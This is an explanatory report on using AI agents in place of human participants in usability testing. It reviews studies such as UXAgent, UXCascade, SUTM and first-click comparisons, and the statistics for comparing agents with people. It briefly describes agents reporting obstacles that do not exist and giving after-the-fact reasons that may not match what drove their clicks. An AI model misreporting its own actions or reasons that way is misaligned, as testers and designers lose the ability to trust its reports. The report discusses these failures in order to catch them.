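# Using AI agents as stand-ins for human users when judging interfaces and instructions

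## What a usability test measures and what an agent is asked to replace

In a usability test, people attempt set tasks with a product, such as an app, a form or a page of instructions, while an observer records where they succeed and where they have trouble. Recruiting people takes time and money, and language models can now operate software, so some designers give the tasks to an agent instead. An agent is a language model that acts in steps to complete a task, for example by clicking, typing or running code. Benchmark builders and people who write specifications (written statements of what a system must do) test their instructions on agents in a similar way. All three groups then use the agent's success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task by a stated criterion, as a proxy for human success, which is harder to measure.

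*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with human users on six tasks in a language-learning app and six in a trip-booking app. GPT-4 worked through the tasks five times each and completed them all. Ten people, five per app, completed 88.2% of the same tasks. Between them, they revealed ten failure points, meaning screens or steps at which a user is confused, hesitates or goes wrong. All the model runs together, including six with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, revealed three. A team that saw only GPT-4's completion rate might well conclude that both apps were clear, even though the researchers had written the tasks around spots where they expected trouble.

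### What a human test records

The usual definition of usability comes from the international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2018). It covers effectiveness (how accurately and completely users reach their goals), efficiency (how much time, effort or money they use to reach them) and satisfaction (how far the experience meets their needs and expectations).

Suppose a participant has to switch the prices in a booking app from dollars to euros. The observer notes whether the prices end up in euros, how long it took, which screens the participant opened and which taps were mistakes. Many observers also ask participants to think aloud, saying what they are looking for and what puzzles them, and to rate the app at the end. A participant who opens three wrong menus before finding the setting counts as a success, just like one who goes straight to it, but the observer can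 tell them apart by their paths and remarks.

Usability tests record more when mistakes can injure someone. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, wants manufacturers to define success for each task in advance and to record errors, repeated attempts, apparent confusion, and "close calls" as well as success. A close call is a potentially harmful mistake from which the user recovers in time. The FDA accepts thinking aloud in early tests but rules it out in the final validation test, because people do not normally describe what they are doing as they use a device. It also tells manufacturers not to use their own employees as participants unless employees are the only users, because they could be biased. A similar concern seems to apply to agents, which may know general software conventions too well, much as employees know the product too well.

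Testers run these sessions mainly to find faults. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen repeats what facilitators tell every participant, "we're not testing you, we're testing the design". On this view, a participant's failure is the useful part of the session because it points to something the designer can change. Nielsen says the main reason to study users is to be surprised, for example when someone forms a wrong idea of the app on the third screen and does something odd on the seventh. He doubts that AI will ever supply such surprises. That forecast dates from the time of GPT-4 and rests on argument rather than measurement, so it deserves less weight than his account of what the tests are for.

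### The cognitive walkthrough

Some methods already manage without participants. In a cognitive walkthrough, evaluators (often usability specialists and members of the product team) take an imagined user through a task one action at a time. *Cognitive Walkthrough* (2014), a textbook chapter, gives the four questions that Cathleen Wharton and colleagues proposed in 1994 for each action. In slightly plainer words:

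1. Will the user be trying to do what this step requires?
2. Will the user notice that the right action is available?
3. Will the user connect that action with the result they want?
4. Once they have taken it, will they see that they have made progress?

A "no" to any of these suggests a problem. The chapter gives the example of an elderly person who is new to the Chrome browser and wants to change the search engine. One step is to open a menu whose icon is three horizontal bars. The evaluators cannot tell a believable story in which this person knows what the bars mean, so they record a failure. An agent trained on large amounts of material from the web would very probably recognise the icon and complete the step without reporting a problem.

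An agent can act as either the participant or the evaluator in a usability test. As a participant, it attempts the task while the tester watches, and only this role produces a success rate. As an evaluator, it predicts what someone else would do. These are different skills, and an agent could be good at one and poor at the other.

### How many participants find how many problems

No single participant runs into every fault, so testers need some idea of how many people are enough. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, supplied a formula. Let L be the chance that one average participant reveals an average problem. That participant misses it with probability 1 − L. If participants are independent of one another, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − L)^n. The share of problems that at least one of them reveals is therefore

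P = 1 − (1 − L)^n

Their data came from five user tests and six expert inspections, and the average L was 0.31. With five participants, P = 1 − 0.69^5 = 1 − 0.156, or about 84%. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, gave the figure as 85% and used it to recommend testing with five people, fixing the problems they reveal, then testing again with five more.

L averaged 0.31 across the studies but ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, so five participants could find anywhere from 47% to 99% of the problems. The result also depends on which five people take part. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups of five from them. Some groups had found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. With groups of ten, the lowest result was 80%. Some problems are also much harder to find than others. If half of them have L = 0.57 and half have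 L = 0.05, the average is still 0.31, but five participants will find about 61% of the problems, because they catch nearly all of the first half and less than a quarter of the second. This is why MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* applies the 85% figure only to problems that affect about a third of users or more.

A tester can also estimate L from the test's own results. Under the formula, two participants together find 2 − L times as many problems as one. If single participants find six problems on average and pairs find ten, L is 2 − 10/6, or about 0.33, and the interface has roughly 18 problems in total. Nielsen and Landauer warn that these estimates vary widely until about six people have taken part.

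Counting each agent run as a participant in the formula creates two difficulties. Runs of one model with one prompt are unlikely to be independent, and if every run behaves alike, fifty runs reveal no more than one. L may also differ between agents and people. If people encounter a problem that the agent never does, L for that problem is 0 among agents, and no value of n will reveal it.

### Simulated users before language models

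Long before language models, researchers wanted to test usability without recruiting anyone. In the 1980s they built the Model Human Processor, which treats a person as a set of perceptual, mental and motor processes, each with a typical speed, and adds up the times to predict how fast someone will do a task. ACT-R, a fuller model of human thinking, includes memory, attention and learning.

Few designers adopted these models. Zhong and colleagues note that such models took too long to build and maintain for complex interfaces. They also cite a 2001 survey of about 110 usability evaluation methods, which found that only a third had any automated support and that the one tool for the cognitive walkthrough helped with the paperwork. Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026), in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, likewise point to the reliance on hand-made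 models and rules.

Agents remove most of that work, since one agent can operate many interfaces without a custom model of each. But the older models started from observations of people, whereas Gao and colleagues note that developers train most computer-operating agents to complete tasks.

### What a success rate mixes together

Whether an attempt succeeds depends on how hard the task is, how able the user is and how clear the material is. A 95% success rate could come from a trivial task on a confusing screen, from an expert on a confusing screen, or from a clear screen, and a designer cannot tell which from the rate alone. ISO likewise defines usability as an outcome for particular users with particular goals in a particular setting, "not an attribute of a product", and says that errors can come from a mismatch between the interface and any of these.

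A toy model shows what this does to agent tests. Suppose that

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + clarity

and that ability minus difficulty is 0 for people and 5 for a strong agent. A redesign raises clarity from 1 to 2. Human success goes from 73% to 88%, which any product team would be glad of. The agent's goes from 99.8% to 99.9%. Fifty runs on each version would most likely produce a hundred successes and no sign that anything had improved. This loss of information when nearly every attempt succeeds is a ceiling effect, and it gets worse as agents get better. The model is generous to the agent, too, because it assumes that whatever makes the material clearer for people also makes it clearer for the agent.

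This report distinguishes two ways that material can be unclear. Ambiguous wording has more than one possible reading. For example, "Delete old drafts and comments" may mean all the comments or only the old ones. Underspecified wording leaves out information needed to settle what is wanted. "Sort the list before you send it" has one reading, but it doesn't say whether to sort by name, date or price. Rewording is enough to fix an ambiguous instruction but not an underspecified one, which needs a fact that only its author may have.

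A capable reader can get past either fault by guessing well, and then the fault doesn't show up in the success rate. It also doesn't show up if the success criterion accepts both readings. In the language-learning app, one task was to find a lesson about food and drink, and the screen offered a block of courses and a section on everyday conversation. One participant thought both were reasonable and said she did not know what to do. The model also listed both as plausible, but it ranked the courses higher and moved on.

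### What the agent's success would have to show

All these tests assume that if the agent managed, people will too. That holds only if both depend on the same features of the material. Instructions that require a password but never give it will stop both a person and an agent. But pale grey text on a white background may stop a person with weak eyesight, while having no effect on an agent that works from a text version of the page, as some do. People and agents can also differ in what they remember. Zhong and colleagues gave the model a record of every earlier screen, while their participants had to rely on recall, which sometimes misled them.

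How closely an agent's results must match those of human users depends on what the tester wants to claim. The most demanding claim is an absolute rate, for example that 88 people in 100 will complete the task. Someone deciding whether a product is safe to release needs a figure of that kind. A designer choosing between two drafts needs only to know which one more people would use successfully. Gao and colleagues train agents to make this kind of comparison between the usability of two versions of a website. A designer with one draft and a week to improve it cares most about which screen or sentence will cause trouble.

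An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an agent that overstates human success by ten points on every draft still ranks the drafts correctly. In *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, which covers twelve papers, Lewis and Sauro found that model-generated answers often correlated with people's answers but missed their averages or their spread. Most of those papers dealt with surveys and psychology experiments, and none had agents operating an interface, so they show that this can happen but little about how often it would in an app. In the opening case, GPT-4 missed the absolute rate by about twelve points, and all the model runs combined did poorly on location. The case did not test ranking, because each app had only one version.

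### Measuring agreement on which tasks fail

An agent and a person can have identical success rates and fail on different tasks. To check location, then, a tester has to compare them task by task. Suppose each attempts the same 50 tasks and each fails 10:

| | Person succeeds | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds | 35 | 5 |
| Agent fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. That sounds good, but two parties who each succeed 80% of the time will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

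kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, the agent and the person would both succeed on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of tasks and both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so pe is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The agent failed on only half of the tasks that the person failed.

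A stronger agent that completes all 50 tasks still agrees with the person on 40 of them, so raw agreement stays at 80%. But chance agreement is now also 80%, so kappa drops to 0. The stronger agent's results contain no information about which ten tasks the person could not do.

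## Setting up a test with simulated users

A simulated user is an agent instructed to behave as a human user would, so that a tester can try out something else on it, such as an interface or a set of instructions. Whether the agent fails on the same tasks as people depends partly on how the tester sets up the runs. If the agent has an easier task than a person would, or sees a different screen, its results are poor evidence about people. To run a test, the tester states a claim, writes tasks, chooses what the agent sees, gives it a persona (a description of a person to act as) and a memory, decides when a run ends, repeats the runs and reads the logs.

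### How UXAgent works

UXAgent runs simulated users on live websites. Lu, Huang and colleagues introduced it in a short paper, *UXAGENT* (2025), and a longer paper with the same main title (2025) explains its parts in detail.

The researcher writes one sample persona and specifies the mix of people they want, such as 10% with low incomes. A persona generator samples characteristics to fit that mix and has a language model write a full persona from each set. Each prompt includes a randomly chosen earlier persona as an example, which makes the results less repetitive.

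A browser connector simplifies each web page's code for the agent and carries out the agent's actions in Chrome. The agent runs two loops at once. The fast loop describes the page, updates a short plan and picks an action, such as clicking a button. The slow loop writes reflections on the session so far and idle thoughts meant to imitate a wandering mind. The loops share a memory, so a reflection can change the fast loop's next plan. Afterwards, the researcher can replay the run, read the agent's notes, or question the agent in a chat window.

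To test the system, its developers made 60 personas, spread evenly over three gender groups and five income brackets. They told each one to "buy a jacket" on WebArena, a practice shopping site that many agent studies use. Forty-five bought something, and runs averaged about nine steps, at around eight seconds per step. Five user-experience (UX) researchers then analysed the results as though the study were their own.

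### Stating the claim and writing the tasks

"Buy a jacket" is a reasonable task for studying how shoppers behave, but it would be a poor test of whether the site is clear. The agents could leave if they found nothing suitable, so the 15 that bought nothing may have struggled with the site or may just not have found a jacket that suited their persona. A test of clarity needs a claim that the result could contradict, such as "most first-time customers can find out what it costs to return a jacket". The tester can then check whether each participant reports the right fee.

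The wording of the task can give the answer away. If the menu has an item called "Returns and refunds", a participant told to "find the returns and refunds page" only has to match words. Asking them instead "The jacket you ordered is too small. What would it cost to send it back?" makes them work out where to look. Human participants can match words too, but the problem is probably worse for an agent that receives the page as text.

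At Walmart, Sharma, Phatak and colleagues (2026, *AI Personas for UX Research in Large Scale Retail*) showed a shopping cart screen to people and to AI personas and asked what the "Quick Add with AI" button would do. Because the question names the button, the answers cannot show whether a shopper would have noticed it.

Other instructions in the prompt matter too. *UXCascade* (Holter, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which testers choose persona traits and goals, run agents on a website and then browse the problems the agents reported. Its prompts direct every agent to focus on usability concerns. This makes the agent an evaluator as well as a participant, and a person looking for faults doesn't use a shop the way a customer does. If the agents are given this instruction, the people they are compared with should be given it too.

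### Choosing what the agent sees

UXAgent's simplified page keeps text, links, buttons and form fields but drops styling, images and layout, so the agents chose jackets without seeing pictures of them. They also didn't need to scroll, because the system gives them the whole page.

The conversion can also hide the faults that the tester is looking for. Suppose a site has a button that many people would miss because it looks like a plain grey box. UXAgent gives the agent a list of everything clickable, and the tester's conversion rules can relabel a generic box as a button. Each element also gets a descriptive name, such as "product.add_to_cart". The agent then has information that the design failed to give people, so its success doesn't show whether the box looks clickable.

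Screenshots help with some of this. UXCascade gives its agents an annotated screenshot and an index of the interactive elements, though the index still reveals what is clickable. Holter and colleagues also found that their agents had trouble with subtle visual cues and were poorly suited to judging a page's appearance. *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI* (Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes vizron, a system that goes further by restricting the agent to actions on the part of the page in view, so the agent must scroll down before it can click a button at the bottom. But vizron also uses the page's code.

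Giving a simulated user only the page code may be enough to test whether the steps of a checkout make sense, but it cannot show whether people will notice a warning.

### Giving the agent a persona

Arends and colleagues found that personas had little effect on the routes their agents took in several trial runs. An agent given the persona of a senior citizen, for example, might comment on the small text and complicated screen but still go straight to the next best option. They attribute this to conflicting instructions. The prompt in Browser-Use, the software that operates the browser for vizron, favours efficient progress towards the goal, while the persona calls for the habits and limits of a particular person. They plan to separate the two, so that the persona determines what to do next and Browser-Use only works out how to do it. They had not yet tested this design.

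*Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards* (Touir, Ktata and Soui, 2026) measures how often simulated users contradict their personas. Car interfaces motivated its workflow, SUTM, but the evaluation used 45 prototypes of common screens such as login, checkout and booking. Persona agents attempt the tasks, and a separate supervisor agent checks their logs. A single agent without a supervisor contradicted its persona 45% of the time, for example by acknowledging a limitation and then acting as if it didn't apply, compared with 0.8% with the supervisor. However, the supervisor downgrades or re-runs inconsistent stretches before anything reaches the report, so the improvement may come mostly from filtering rather than from agents behaving more like the people described.

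An agent can also report an obstacle that doesn't exist. One playing a nervous first-time buyer might abandon a checkout and report that the site required an account, even though it offered guest checkout. The explanation would look believable in the log, and a designer might spend a day trying to fix a defect that isn't there. To catch such cases, SUTM's supervisor checks that the element an agent refers to existed at that step.

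Touir and colleagues compared the reported problems with those human experts had found by inspecting the same prototypes. On problems covered by an ISO standard for interactive systems, 75% of the unsupervised agent's reports matched an expert's, against 91% with supervision. The supervised version found 85% of the experts' problems and the unsupervised agent found 88%, so the supervisor's checks removed many doubtful reports while missing only slightly more of what the experts found. But the experts inspected screens rather than watching users, so some of the matched problems may never affect a real user.

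Disabilities are especially hard to simulate with a written persona. One SUTM persona, David L., had a form of colour blindness and failed to filter products by colour because he could not tell the swatches apart. Adding text labels solved the problem. Unlabelled swatches are a real fault, but the model presumably received the screen in full colour, so it failed because the persona was described as colour blind rather than because it could not see the difference. Recolouring the screenshot to match what a colour-blind person sees would probably be a fairer test.

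Personas can also misrepresent what users already know. Sharma and colleagues found that their personas sometimes assumed knowledge of how "Quick Add" worked, which human participants lacked. With a company's internal software, an agent may instead know less than real users. Arends and colleagues point out that employees know the process behind such an application well, while a model has had no exposure to it. The agent might then fail on screens that staff find easy, unless the tester supplies the background documents.

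### Setting the memory

Human participants forget things, and a complete record of earlier screens, like the one Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4, removes that source of error. UXAgent is more selective. It stores everything, but at each step it retrieves only the memories with the highest scores:

score = (w1 × importance + w2 × relevance + w3 × recency) × w4

Importance is a language model's rating of how closely a memory relates to the agent's original goal. Relevance measures how similar the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Recency falls with age as e^(−k × age), and the developers set k to 1, so a memory loses about 63% of its recency with each unit of time. The weights w1 to w3 differ between modules. The fast loop favours recent memories, while the slow loop favours relevant ones. The last weight, w4, depends on whether the memory is an observation, an action, a plan or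 a thought.

This limits what the agent has in mind at any moment, but it is unlike human forgetting. A person may half-remember that the returns link was "somewhere at the bottom" and look in the wrong place, whereas UXAgent retrieves memories word for word. The importance rating also builds in an assumption about attention. The developers included it because people often ignore advertisements, so the system gives advertisements low scores. If a tester wants to know whether a banner distracts customers, those scores largely determine the answer before the first run.

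Memory between runs is easier to control. Arends and colleagues note that a person can test an application as a newcomer only once, whereas a tester can clear an agent's memory and start again. Every run should start with an empty memory if the claim is about first-time users. For claims about returning customers, the agent needs a record of an earlier visit, preferably an incomplete one.

### Deciding when to stop and how often to repeat

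The systems end their runs in different ways. UXCascade caps each agent at 25 steps to balance realism and cost. SUTM gives each persona a step budget and also guards against agents that keep repeating an action or observing without acting. UXAgent lets the agent quit, which represents a user closing the browser. In vizron, a run continues until the agent judges that it has finished.

A low cap on the number of steps can turn a slow success into a failure. Without a cap, an agent might try every menu long after most customers would have left, which inflates the success rate. Watching a few people do the task and noting how long they persist can help set the limit. The tester should also check the result independently, because an agent can mistakenly treat an order as placed and stop. Agents that gave up should be logged separately from those that ran out of steps, because only the first group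 resembles frustrated customers.

One run per persona is not enough to compare personas. UXAgent's trial ran each of its 60 personas once, so if one persona bought a jacket and another didn't, the cause could have been the persona or chance. Running each persona several times would distinguish the two. The extra runs usually don't take long. At UXCascade's 20 to 30 seconds a step, a run that uses all 25 steps takes roughly 8 to 12 minutes.

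More runs don't necessarily bring more variety, though. UXCascade uses a setting that encourages varied output and combines traits into many personas, yet Holter and colleagues found that its agents varied much less than people in what they clicked and explored. Sharma and colleagues argue that Nielsen and Landauer's formula "extends naturally" to AI personas, so that a handful will find most problems. They have not shown that the formula holds, because they compared broad themes, such as trust and control, and did not estimate how many separate problems each persona found.

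If the tester keeps revising the prompt between rounds, the personas may also come to match the users they are compared with but no others. This can happen in the Walmart workflow, where the tester compares the personas' feedback with data from real users, revises the prompt where the two disagree, and runs the simulation again. A fair check then requires people whose answers weren't used in the revisions.

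### Reading the logs

Each run produces a list of actions, a final outcome and a lot of text. It helps to start with the actions because, as with human participants, the outcome alone doesn't show wrong turns.

The UXAgent trial shows how easily a reader can find patterns that aren't there. One of the five researchers remarked that most of the agents named Jake had bought a jacket, although the system had assigned names at random. Another sorted a single spreadsheet column, which scrambled the rows, and drew wrong conclusions. Several noticed that non-binary agents bought less often, and one suggested that the shop had few unisex jackets. In one log, an agent searched for a unisex jacket, clicked on a women's one and left without buying anything. The longer UXAgent paper treats this as proof of the hypothesis, but one log can only illustrate it and doesn't rule out a stereotype in the model.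 Another researcher suspected that the model reflected a stereotype about how much men and women buy.

The short paper has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues report that spending rose with income, from an average of $28.41 in the lowest bracket to $75.34 in the highest. But the average twice fell from one bracket to the next higher one, and each bracket had only about 12 agents.

A tidy presentation can make results from simulated users look more reliable than they are. In Holter and colleagues' study, several professionals accepted UXCascade's findings without checking them, though they double-checked comments from real people. UXCascade saves the page code, the prompt and a screenshot at each step, so a tester can check, for example, whether a button the agent reported missing was actually on the page.

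### Whether stated reasons explain the clicks

Agents readily produce explanations, which may be the most persuasive part of the log but are also the hardest to verify. Touir and colleagues warn that a model that both acts and explains can rationalise afterwards, along the lines of "I failed, therefore the UI is bad".

The order in which a system produces its text gives a first clue to whether that text influenced the agent's actions. In UXAgent, the planning module writes a plan and a rationale, and the action module then uses the plan to choose a click. The plan can therefore influence the click, although something the agent didn't mention may have influenced it more. In vizron, the agent chooses its action first and writes the comment afterwards. That comment goes into a memory that shapes later comments but not later clicks, at least as Arends and colleagues describe it. If so, a complaint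 about small text couldn't slow the agent down. In UXAgent's chat window, the agent answers questions only after the session ends.

The prompt can also dictate the reasons agents give for their actions. UXCascade tells its agents to justify their decisions with their assigned traits. When an agent with an "older user" trait says it avoided a menu because of its age, it may just be following that instruction.

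None of these teams measured how often the stated reason was the real cause. Touir and colleagues' 45% comes closest, but it counts contradictions, and an explanation can fit the persona and the clicks and still be false. Arends and colleagues suggest checking instead whether agents with different personas take meaningfully different routes.

A more direct test is to change whatever the agent gave as its reason. If an agent explains that it clicked "Deals" because of a bright banner, the tester can remove the banner and run the same step ten times, and also run it ten times on the original page for comparison. If the agent clicks "Deals" just as often without the banner, the banner was probably not the cause. UXCascade can already replay a single step on an edited page, and SUTM re-runs its personas after each proposed repair. Their developers built these features to check repairs, but the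 features would also work for checking an agent's stated reasons.

### Using the runs as a pilot

The UXAgent paper argues for using the system to pilot a study rather than to replace participants, so that researchers find flaws in their plan before they take up people's time. This matters most when participants are scarce, as in studies of older adults, because the team may not be able to run the study again.

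The five researchers mostly used it that way. One realised that the plan counted actions but should also record their type. Another liked being able to revise the study and run it again quickly. The researchers found the data helpful but "not like real humans", partly because the agents' notes were so detailed, and one said that real users "won't think like that". They also worried about bias and found the raw notes hard to read. Their favourite feature was the interview with the agent, which they rated 4.8 on average, compared with 3.0 for the realism of the data. However, the interview was also the feature least connected to what the agent did. Five people's opinions are weak evidence in any case, and the developers did not compare the agents' shopping with that of real customers.

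Holter and colleagues planted problems in a T-shirt shop's site and had eight professionals look for them. Exploring the site unaided, the professionals found an average of 3.6 problems. They then found another 2.9 in ten minutes with UXCascade and another 2.6 in ten minutes with a report of comments from ten ordinary users, with the order of the two varied. With only eight professionals, that gap is too small to favour either source. It also reflects presentation, since UXCascade sorted its findings by goal and severity while the human comments came as a plain list. One professional missed the feeling in comments such as "this promo code feels like a scam".

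*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that turns a published study consisting of text and questions into a program and runs it on simulated participants. Its Show command presents information, and its Ask command collects an answer. Participants remember both by default, but the researcher can switch memory off for a single question. The researcher can then ask a participant what it understood without affecting its later answers. The toolkit also records what each participant had in its context when it answered.

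Twelve social scientists tried the toolkit on studies they knew well, and all of them wanted to use it before collecting data from people. While converting the studies, before any simulated participant had answered a question, the software flagged 98 missing, unclear or conflicting details for the scientists to settle. In one case, the paper's method section described a different scale from the one in the experiment. Part of the benefit of such a pilot therefore comes from having to write out the full procedure, whether or not the agents behave like people.

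## Testing apps and web pages

Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were poor at imitating users of language-learning and trip-booking apps. In a second experiment, however, the models were fairly good at predicting where users would have trouble.

### Completing tasks in two apps

The researchers first collected screenshots of every screen in each app and recorded which tap led where. One copy of the model acted as the user and named the element it wanted to tap. Another acted as the facilitator and fetched the next screenshot. The ten human participants thought aloud over a video call and told a researcher what to tap. Eight of them were aged 18 to 23, and most used similar apps at least a few times a month, but none had used these two. Older or less experienced participants would probably have had more trouble.

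| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions of six tasks | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per completed task | 10.37 | 7.56 | 7.50 |

People failed about seven of their 60 attempts, while Gemini failed one of its 36. Anyone relying on either model's completion rate would have overestimated how many people would finish and missed how many would have trouble, since six of the ten participants ran into difficulties. Even when people succeeded, they needed over a third more steps than the models.

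The gap in failure points (ten for people, three for all the model runs together) is harder to interpret. The researchers counted a failure point whenever the explanation for an action showed confusion or uncertainty, so the count depends on what people and models put into words. The paper also reports an average of 7.5 failure points per person but only ten in total. These can't both be counts of distinct points across the two apps, because each person used only one app. Still, the models averaged 0.6 or fewer per run, so the difference would be large however the points were counted.

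The models' success also depended on the prompt. In early trials, the researchers asked the model what it would do next and why, and it wandered almost at random. When it was meant to find a lesson about ordering food and drink, it tapped an advertisement for unlocking all the German courses. The researchers then told it to list every plausible action, rate each one and choose on that basis. They also told it what to do if it got stuck. After that, its performance was stable. A tester might therefore have judged the same app confusing with the first prompt and clear with the final one.

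### Why people took more steps

Zhong and colleagues give two main reasons for the longer routes. One is that people explored. To find a podcast about German, users had to open the "Explore" tab, and the model went straight there. One participant thought "Live", "Explore" and "Review" all looked relevant. She tried "Live", then "Review", before finding the podcasts under "Explore". She said that as a new user she wanted to see what each option contained anyway. In the booking app, another participant looked for a nature activity in Amsterdam under a "Nature" tab, found nothing about Amsterdam, and went back to the search bar. The model had considered the same tab but chose the search bar to avoid a possible detour.

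In both cases the model had listed the options that distracted people, but it then picked the most likely option, which was correct. The researchers suspect that their prompt encouraged this, because it made the model choose a single next action, whereas participants didn't realise that they had to choose. The prompt also told the model to "be exploratory", but that evidently wasn't enough to offset this.

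The other reason is memory. One participant who wanted to set a weekly goal thought she had seen the setting under "Learning plan", but it was under the profile icon. Another first thought, correctly, of going to the learning plan, but went to the "Review" tab instead because she remembered something about food there. The model, which had a full record of the session, never made this kind of mistake.

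Both causes come partly from how the researchers set up the runs, so a different set-up might narrow the gap. Zhong and colleagues suggest prompting models to explore more or to misremember, but they did not try it. An agent with a worse memory would make more mistakes, but it might not make them on the same screens as people.

### Predicting where people will struggle

For the second experiment, the researchers kept the same apps and tasks but asked the models to rate each screen as not at all, slightly or very confusing. In one version, the model rated screens while working through the task, with its full history available. In the other, it saw the screens that participants had visited, one at a time, with the task but no history. Each model did each version three times. GPT-4 called only about two of its 70 or so screens "very confusing", so the researchers counted either "slightly" or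 "very" confusing as a warning.

During the walkthrough, the warnings predicted where people had trouble. The odds ratios for GPT-4 ranged from 5.45 to 7.50 across three runs. For Gemini, they ranged from 2.22 to 5.48 in the paper's table, although its text gives 4.72 as the highest. All six results were statistically significant.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. Suppose people were confused by 10% of the screens that the model rated clear, which is odds of 1 to 9. With an odds ratio of 6, the odds for the screens it flagged would be 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of confusion. A designer without time to check all 70 screens would do well to start with the flagged ones. But the odds ratio doesn't show how many real failure points the model missed or how many screens it flagged that people found clear.

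The ratings of isolated screens were much less useful. Their odds ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.19, and only one run in three was significant for each model. The ratings were also less consistent from run to run. With the history, kappa between runs of the same model averaged a little over 0.6, while without it two of GPT-4's runs agreed slightly less than chance would predict. One task was to find an outdoor day trip in Amsterdam and save it. When the model saw only the screen for choosing a city, it gave a warning because nothing there mentioned day trips or saving. With the history, it treated choosing a city as an ordinary step.

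The same models were therefore poor participants but fairly useful evaluators. Predicting trouble requires considering what else a person might reasonably try, whereas completing a task only requires finding one route that works. In the first experiment, GPT-4's list of plausible actions often contained this information, but a success rate leaves it out. A tester can collect both by asking for a confusion rating at every step, then use the ratings to decide where to look and ignore the 100% success rate. Gao and colleagues go further and train agents on usability judgments.

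The predictions may be somewhat weaker elsewhere, because the researchers built the tasks around spots where they expected trouble and checked the ratings against the same ten people whose results had prompted the second experiment. A model that takes a short route also can't rate the screens it skips, and people may have got lost on some of those. Testers could have the model rate likely wrong turns as well.

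### Where people click first

A first-click test shows people a picture of a page and asks where they would click to do a given task. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) repeated twelve of these tests with GPT models. Various organisations had run the original tests for their own design work, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks in all. Most of the pictures showed desktop websites, in fields such as healthcare and transport.

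The main comparison used GPT-4.1. The researchers had found that the model could not give accurate coordinates, so they gave it a list of clickable elements, with their labels and positions, alongside each picture. The list included everything participants had clicked. One prompt described the whole sample, including its mix of ages, education, personality and relevant experience, and asked how many people would click each element.

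To compare the model's clicks with people's, the researchers used several measures. Suppose a page has three elements and the clicks divide like this:

| | Search box | Menu | Contact link |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Entropy measures how widely the clicks are spread. If p is the share of clicks on each element and k is the number of elements, then

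normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log k

Normalized entropy is 0 if everyone clicks the same element and 1 if the clicks are spread evenly. Here it is 0.94 for people and 0.30 for the model. Entropy doesn't show whether the clicks are in the right places. If the model had put 50% of its clicks on the contact link and 20% on the search box, its entropy would match people's exactly.

The Jensen-Shannon distance does take the places into account. First, average the two rows to get M, which is 70%, 20% and 10%. Then measure how far each row is from that average:

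distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

Here p, q and m are the shares for people, the model and the average. An element with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The first sum is 0.133 and the second is 0.226, so the distance is √0.180, or 0.42. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no element in common.

In this example, people and the model both chose the search box most often, so a designer who compared only the top choice would think the model had done well. But 20% of people chose the contact link, possibly because they couldn't find the information on the page, and the model's results don't show that.

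GPT-4.1's most-clicked element matched people's in 71% of tasks and differed in about 13 of the 45. The click distributions differed significantly in 53% of tasks, and the average distance between them was 0.48. The model's clicks were less varied than people's, with an average entropy of 0.43 compared with 0.61, and about five different elements used per task compared with nine. The order below the top choice was also mostly wrong, with only 16% of elements holding the same rank in both sets on average.

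The 53% depends partly on the number of participants, because a test with many participants can detect even small differences. The distributions may also have differed in the other 47% of tasks, since a test with few participants can miss even large differences. The 71% would be more informative alongside a simple baseline, such as a rule that always picks the label closest in meaning to the task. The researchers did not test such a rule, which might do nearly as well.

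The model usually gave one element the overwhelming majority of clicks, whether or not it was the right one. It often left out elements that people had favoured, sometimes including their first choice, and gave clicks to others that almost nobody had chosen. People misread labels, clicked banners that looked interactive and turned to the contact page when they could not find an answer. The simulated clicks mostly lacked these errors, which a first-click test is meant to find.

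The design looks clearer than it is if the element the model picks most often is the intended target, and otherwise the team may fix a problem that no user has. So these results don't support using GPT to estimate what share of people will click correctly, and they give little support for using it to locate mistakes. GPT is better at predicting the most popular element, but it would still mislead a designer in more than a quarter of tasks.

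Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole routes. They measured how far each route was from the correct ones using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance. People scored 0.28, Gemini 0.10 and GPT-4 0.05. In both studies, people chose a range of reasonable options, while each model settled on one.

### Changing the persona, the settings and the model

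People who sell or build simulated users often answer such findings by proposing better personas or a newer model. Kuric and colleagues tested several of these remedies:

| | People | GPT-4.1, whole sample | GPT-4.1, one persona at a time | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with significantly different clicks | – | 53% | 96% | 44% |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | – | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
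| Entropy | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Elements clicked per task | 9.00 | 5.38 | 1.16 | 6.51 |

Simulating participants one at a time gave much worse results. Nearly all the personas clicked the same element, even though each had its own age, education, personality and experience. The element they clicked most often matched people's most common choice about as often as before, so one run would have been almost as informative as all of them. This matters for systems such as UXAgent that give each agent its own persona.

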